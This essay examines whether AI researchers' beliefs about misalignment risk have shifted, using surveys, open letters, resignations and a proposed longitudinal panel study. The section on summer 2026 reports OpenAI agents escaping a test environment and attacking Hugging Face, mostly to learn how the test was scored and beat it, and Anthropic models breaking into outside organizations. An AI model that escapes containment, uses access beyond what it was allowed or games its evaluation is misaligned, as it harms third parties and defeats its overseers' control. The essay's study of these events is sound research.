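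The meaning of "catastrophe" varies even more between studies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, and one bad year of cybercrime might cause a loss that large. Using that definition, a panel of 272 experts in late 2025 judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results within five years. This sounds far more alarming than anything AI Impacts has found, but the difference in definitions makes the findings hard to compare.

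O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all, because they think it treats people as prophets and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. Their own question asks only about a researcher's greatest worry, so it would miss someone whose estimate of the risk rose from 1% to 8% but who still worried most about jobs.

### The summer of 2026

During a test of their hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from the closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research to investigate. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that they found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack, mostly to find out how the test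 was scored and how to beat it. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during badly configured tests.

More than 1,250 people, many of them employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They told the US government that society might need "the option to buy time" and did not yet have the means to slow AI development deliberately. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* quotes three signatories on why they signed. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI cited superhuman software engineering and new mathematics, achieved within four years of most people's first conversation with an AI. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist at Meta AI, said that society might not be ready for such rapid progress. Kim Stachenfeld of Google spoke of understanding the consequences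 of a technology used on a massive scale.

All three talked about what AI can now do and how widely it is used. These reasons don't depend on premises 2 to 4, so someone who worries only about misuse could have given them. The letter is good evidence that events have made people in the companies more likely to want a slower pace, but much weaker evidence that they have accepted the misalignment argument.

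Then in September Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Several well-known researchers backed him. In the news they looked like converts, but most had held similar views for years:

- Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He had called alignment a hard, unsolved problem the year before, and he still thought the risk from present models was low.
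- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10% and called that "ridiculously high", as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In his earlier review of Carlsmith's report he had given 9%, though for a somewhat different outcome.
- Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. In 2023 he had already put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. What seems new is how soon he thinks it could happen.

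Alex Turner comes closest to a reversal. In 2024 he wrote that there was almost no evidence that lightly trained language models would start to scheme. He left Google DeepMind in June 2026, and in September he said Coxon was right that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes him as saying that it had been "literally my day job" to think about how to stop that. But his September remark was about what researchers believe, and his 2024 doubts had never covered systems trained to act as autonomous agents. He did not withdraw his criticism of the counting argument in September.

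So September changed how openly these people spoke more than it changed what they thought. This is consistent with Bensinger's claim that convinced researchers keep quiet until others speak. It also shows that a public statement doesn't necessarily mean a researcher has changed their mind. That autumn Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of the big laboratories. It says that it found the interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented.

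In the same month, Hinton and Bengio wrote a paper about the pace of AI progress with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and others. The paper matters politically because people who run the laboratories wrote it with their critics. It adds little evidence that researchers have changed their minds, because Hinton and Bengio had changed theirs in 2023 and Clark had helped found a company to work on AI safety.

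### Who has not moved

LeCun has left Meta, but he still thinks that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, so in his view the systems that alarmed Hinton are the wrong kind to worry about. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, denies that even the newest models are AGI. He is hard to classify because he also signed the 2023 pause letter and wants strict regulation of AI that he considers unreliable.

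Narayanan and Kapoor said that strong AGI by about 2035 would prove them wrong, and that date has not yet passed. They already accepted that current methods produce misaligned systems, so an escape from a badly secured test should not much surprise them. Their view would be harder to defend if such systems kept escaping after companies had seriously tried to contain them.

Less famous researchers were also still divided. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published before the July attack, reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, who disagreed about whether AI could improve itself in a runaway process. In early October, the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26% thought AI was already improving itself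 in this way, while 35% thought it would take between three and 25 years. About half said AGI still needed a fundamental breakthrough. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and about 10% expected it to be extremely bad.

The October poll is small, but it is the best available evidence of what researchers thought after the attack. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the most advanced AI development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, 34% had preferred a slower pace of progress. A rise from 34% to more than half would be too large to attribute to chance, even with only 103 people. But the questions differed, and a news outlet's poll may attract people who want to comment on the news.

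### An accident that both sides had predicted

The July attack looks like an event that could change minds, since the skeptical forecasters of 2023 had asked for events instead of theory. People still needed an argument to decide what the attack was evidence of.

An alignment researcher could point out that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They had a test to pass, and access to other people's computers helped them pass it. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, combined with the reward hacking that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described in 2016. The Los Angeles Times said the incident was partly what "AI doomers" had long worried about.

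A skeptic could instead say of the same events that a company failed to secure a test and people discovered the fault while the systems were still too weak to do lasting harm. Rohin Shah had predicted in 2019 that problems would appear in this order. The skeptic could also cite Information Age's report on how Hugging Face responded. Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but their built-in restrictions got in the way, so it turned to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which contained the agents where people had failed. LeCun had proposed roughly this defense to Russell in 2019.

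How much such an event should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely the event was if the argument is right than if it is wrong. Suppose a researcher gives the argument a 5% chance of being right and thinks an attack like this was three times as likely if it is. Her odds go from 1:19 to 3:19, which raises her probability to about 14%. A colleague may think that any program with so much access would eventually have escaped, whether or not the argument is right, in which case he should stay at 5%. A third person, who has never heard of instrumental convergence, will probably see the attack as a computer security problem.

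The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* found a similar split over another 2026 event, Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from general release. Panelists predicted when governments would begin to restrict AI models. Those who expected early restrictions took Anthropic's decision as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived, while those who expected late restrictions argued that voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action.

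If this is right, outreach can matter a lot and still appear to fail. Alignment researchers might explain why a system could resist correction, and their listeners might nod but change nothing. If an accident happens five years later, the people who heard the explanation are the ones who see a pattern in it. A survey taken the day after the conversation would find no effect, and in one taken after the accident, the accident would look like the only cause. Hinton's and Bengio's accounts fit this description fairly well.

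### New people or changed minds

The balance of opinion in a field can also shift without anyone in it changing their mind. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, 300 of them worried about AI. Over a few years 200 leave, 60 of them worried, and 300 young people join, 180 of them worried. If nobody changes their mind after joining, the field now has 1,100 researchers, 420 of them worried, and the worried share has risen from 30% to 38%.

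Each AI Impacts survey samples researchers who published in a particular year, and ML has grown so fast that the arrival of new researchers, rather than changed minds, could explain much of the trend across the surveys. Garfinkel faced the same problem in 2020 when considering whether alignment researchers had changed their minds, and had only people's memories as evidence.

Zhang and colleagues made the one serious attempt to settle this question for ML researchers. In 2019 they surveyed new people and also wrote again to all 352 respondents from 2016. Eighty-four replied, and the researchers could match 49 of them to their earlier forecasts. The date for an even chance of human-level AI barely changed between the two years' samples, from 2058 to 2060, but among the 49 people who answered twice it moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people this could be chance, and the question was about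 timing, not danger. Still, the result does show that a steady average can hide considerable changes in individual forecasts.

### A study that could tell

Zhang and colleagues called for a larger panel that follows the same people for longer. With a few additions, such a panel could distinguish between the explanations.

The researchers would start with a random sample of recent ML authors and record what each thinks of each of the five premises and how well they can explain the argument in their own words. They would then randomly assign them to three groups. The first would spend an hour discussing misalignment with someone who can answer objections, the second would have an equally friendly hour-long conversation about a different subject, such as bias or copyright, and the third would have no conversation. Everyone would also write down which events in the next few years would change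 their estimates, and by how much.

After that the team would ask the same questions in the same words for several years. Because accidents are unpredictable, a random part of the panel should answer each month, so that whenever an accident happened, some members would have answered just before it and others just after. The team would keep following people who left the field, and it would add new authors every year but report their answers separately.

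Each explanation predicts a different result. If arguments alone persuade researchers, the group that discussed misalignment should become more worried than the other two within weeks, and remain so during quiet periods. If events alone persuade them, all three groups should become more worried by similar amounts after an accident. If events mainly persuade people who know what to look for, the groups should have similar levels of worry until something happens, and then diverge. If newcomers are replacing skeptics, the field's average level of worry should rise while that of the original members stays the same.

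The conversations would have to be good. An alignment researcher and a skeptic should write the questions together so that neither can later blame the wording. The panel should also record what people work on, since a researcher can change projects without changing their estimate of the risk, or the reverse.

The main obstacle to such a study is the number of researchers it needs. If 15% of people without a conversation become clearly more worried, compared with 25% of those who have one, detecting that difference reliably takes about 250 people in each group at the end. Only 24% of the 2016 respondents answered Zhang and colleagues three years later. At that rate, a study with three groups would have to begin with more than 3,000 researchers, about twice as many as AI Impacts had in its last survey. But Gates got replies from nearly everyone contacted a few months after the paid interviews.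 Paying people and getting to know them would therefore let a study start with far fewer participants, though a friendlier interviewer makes it harder to tell whether an answer is sincere or polite.
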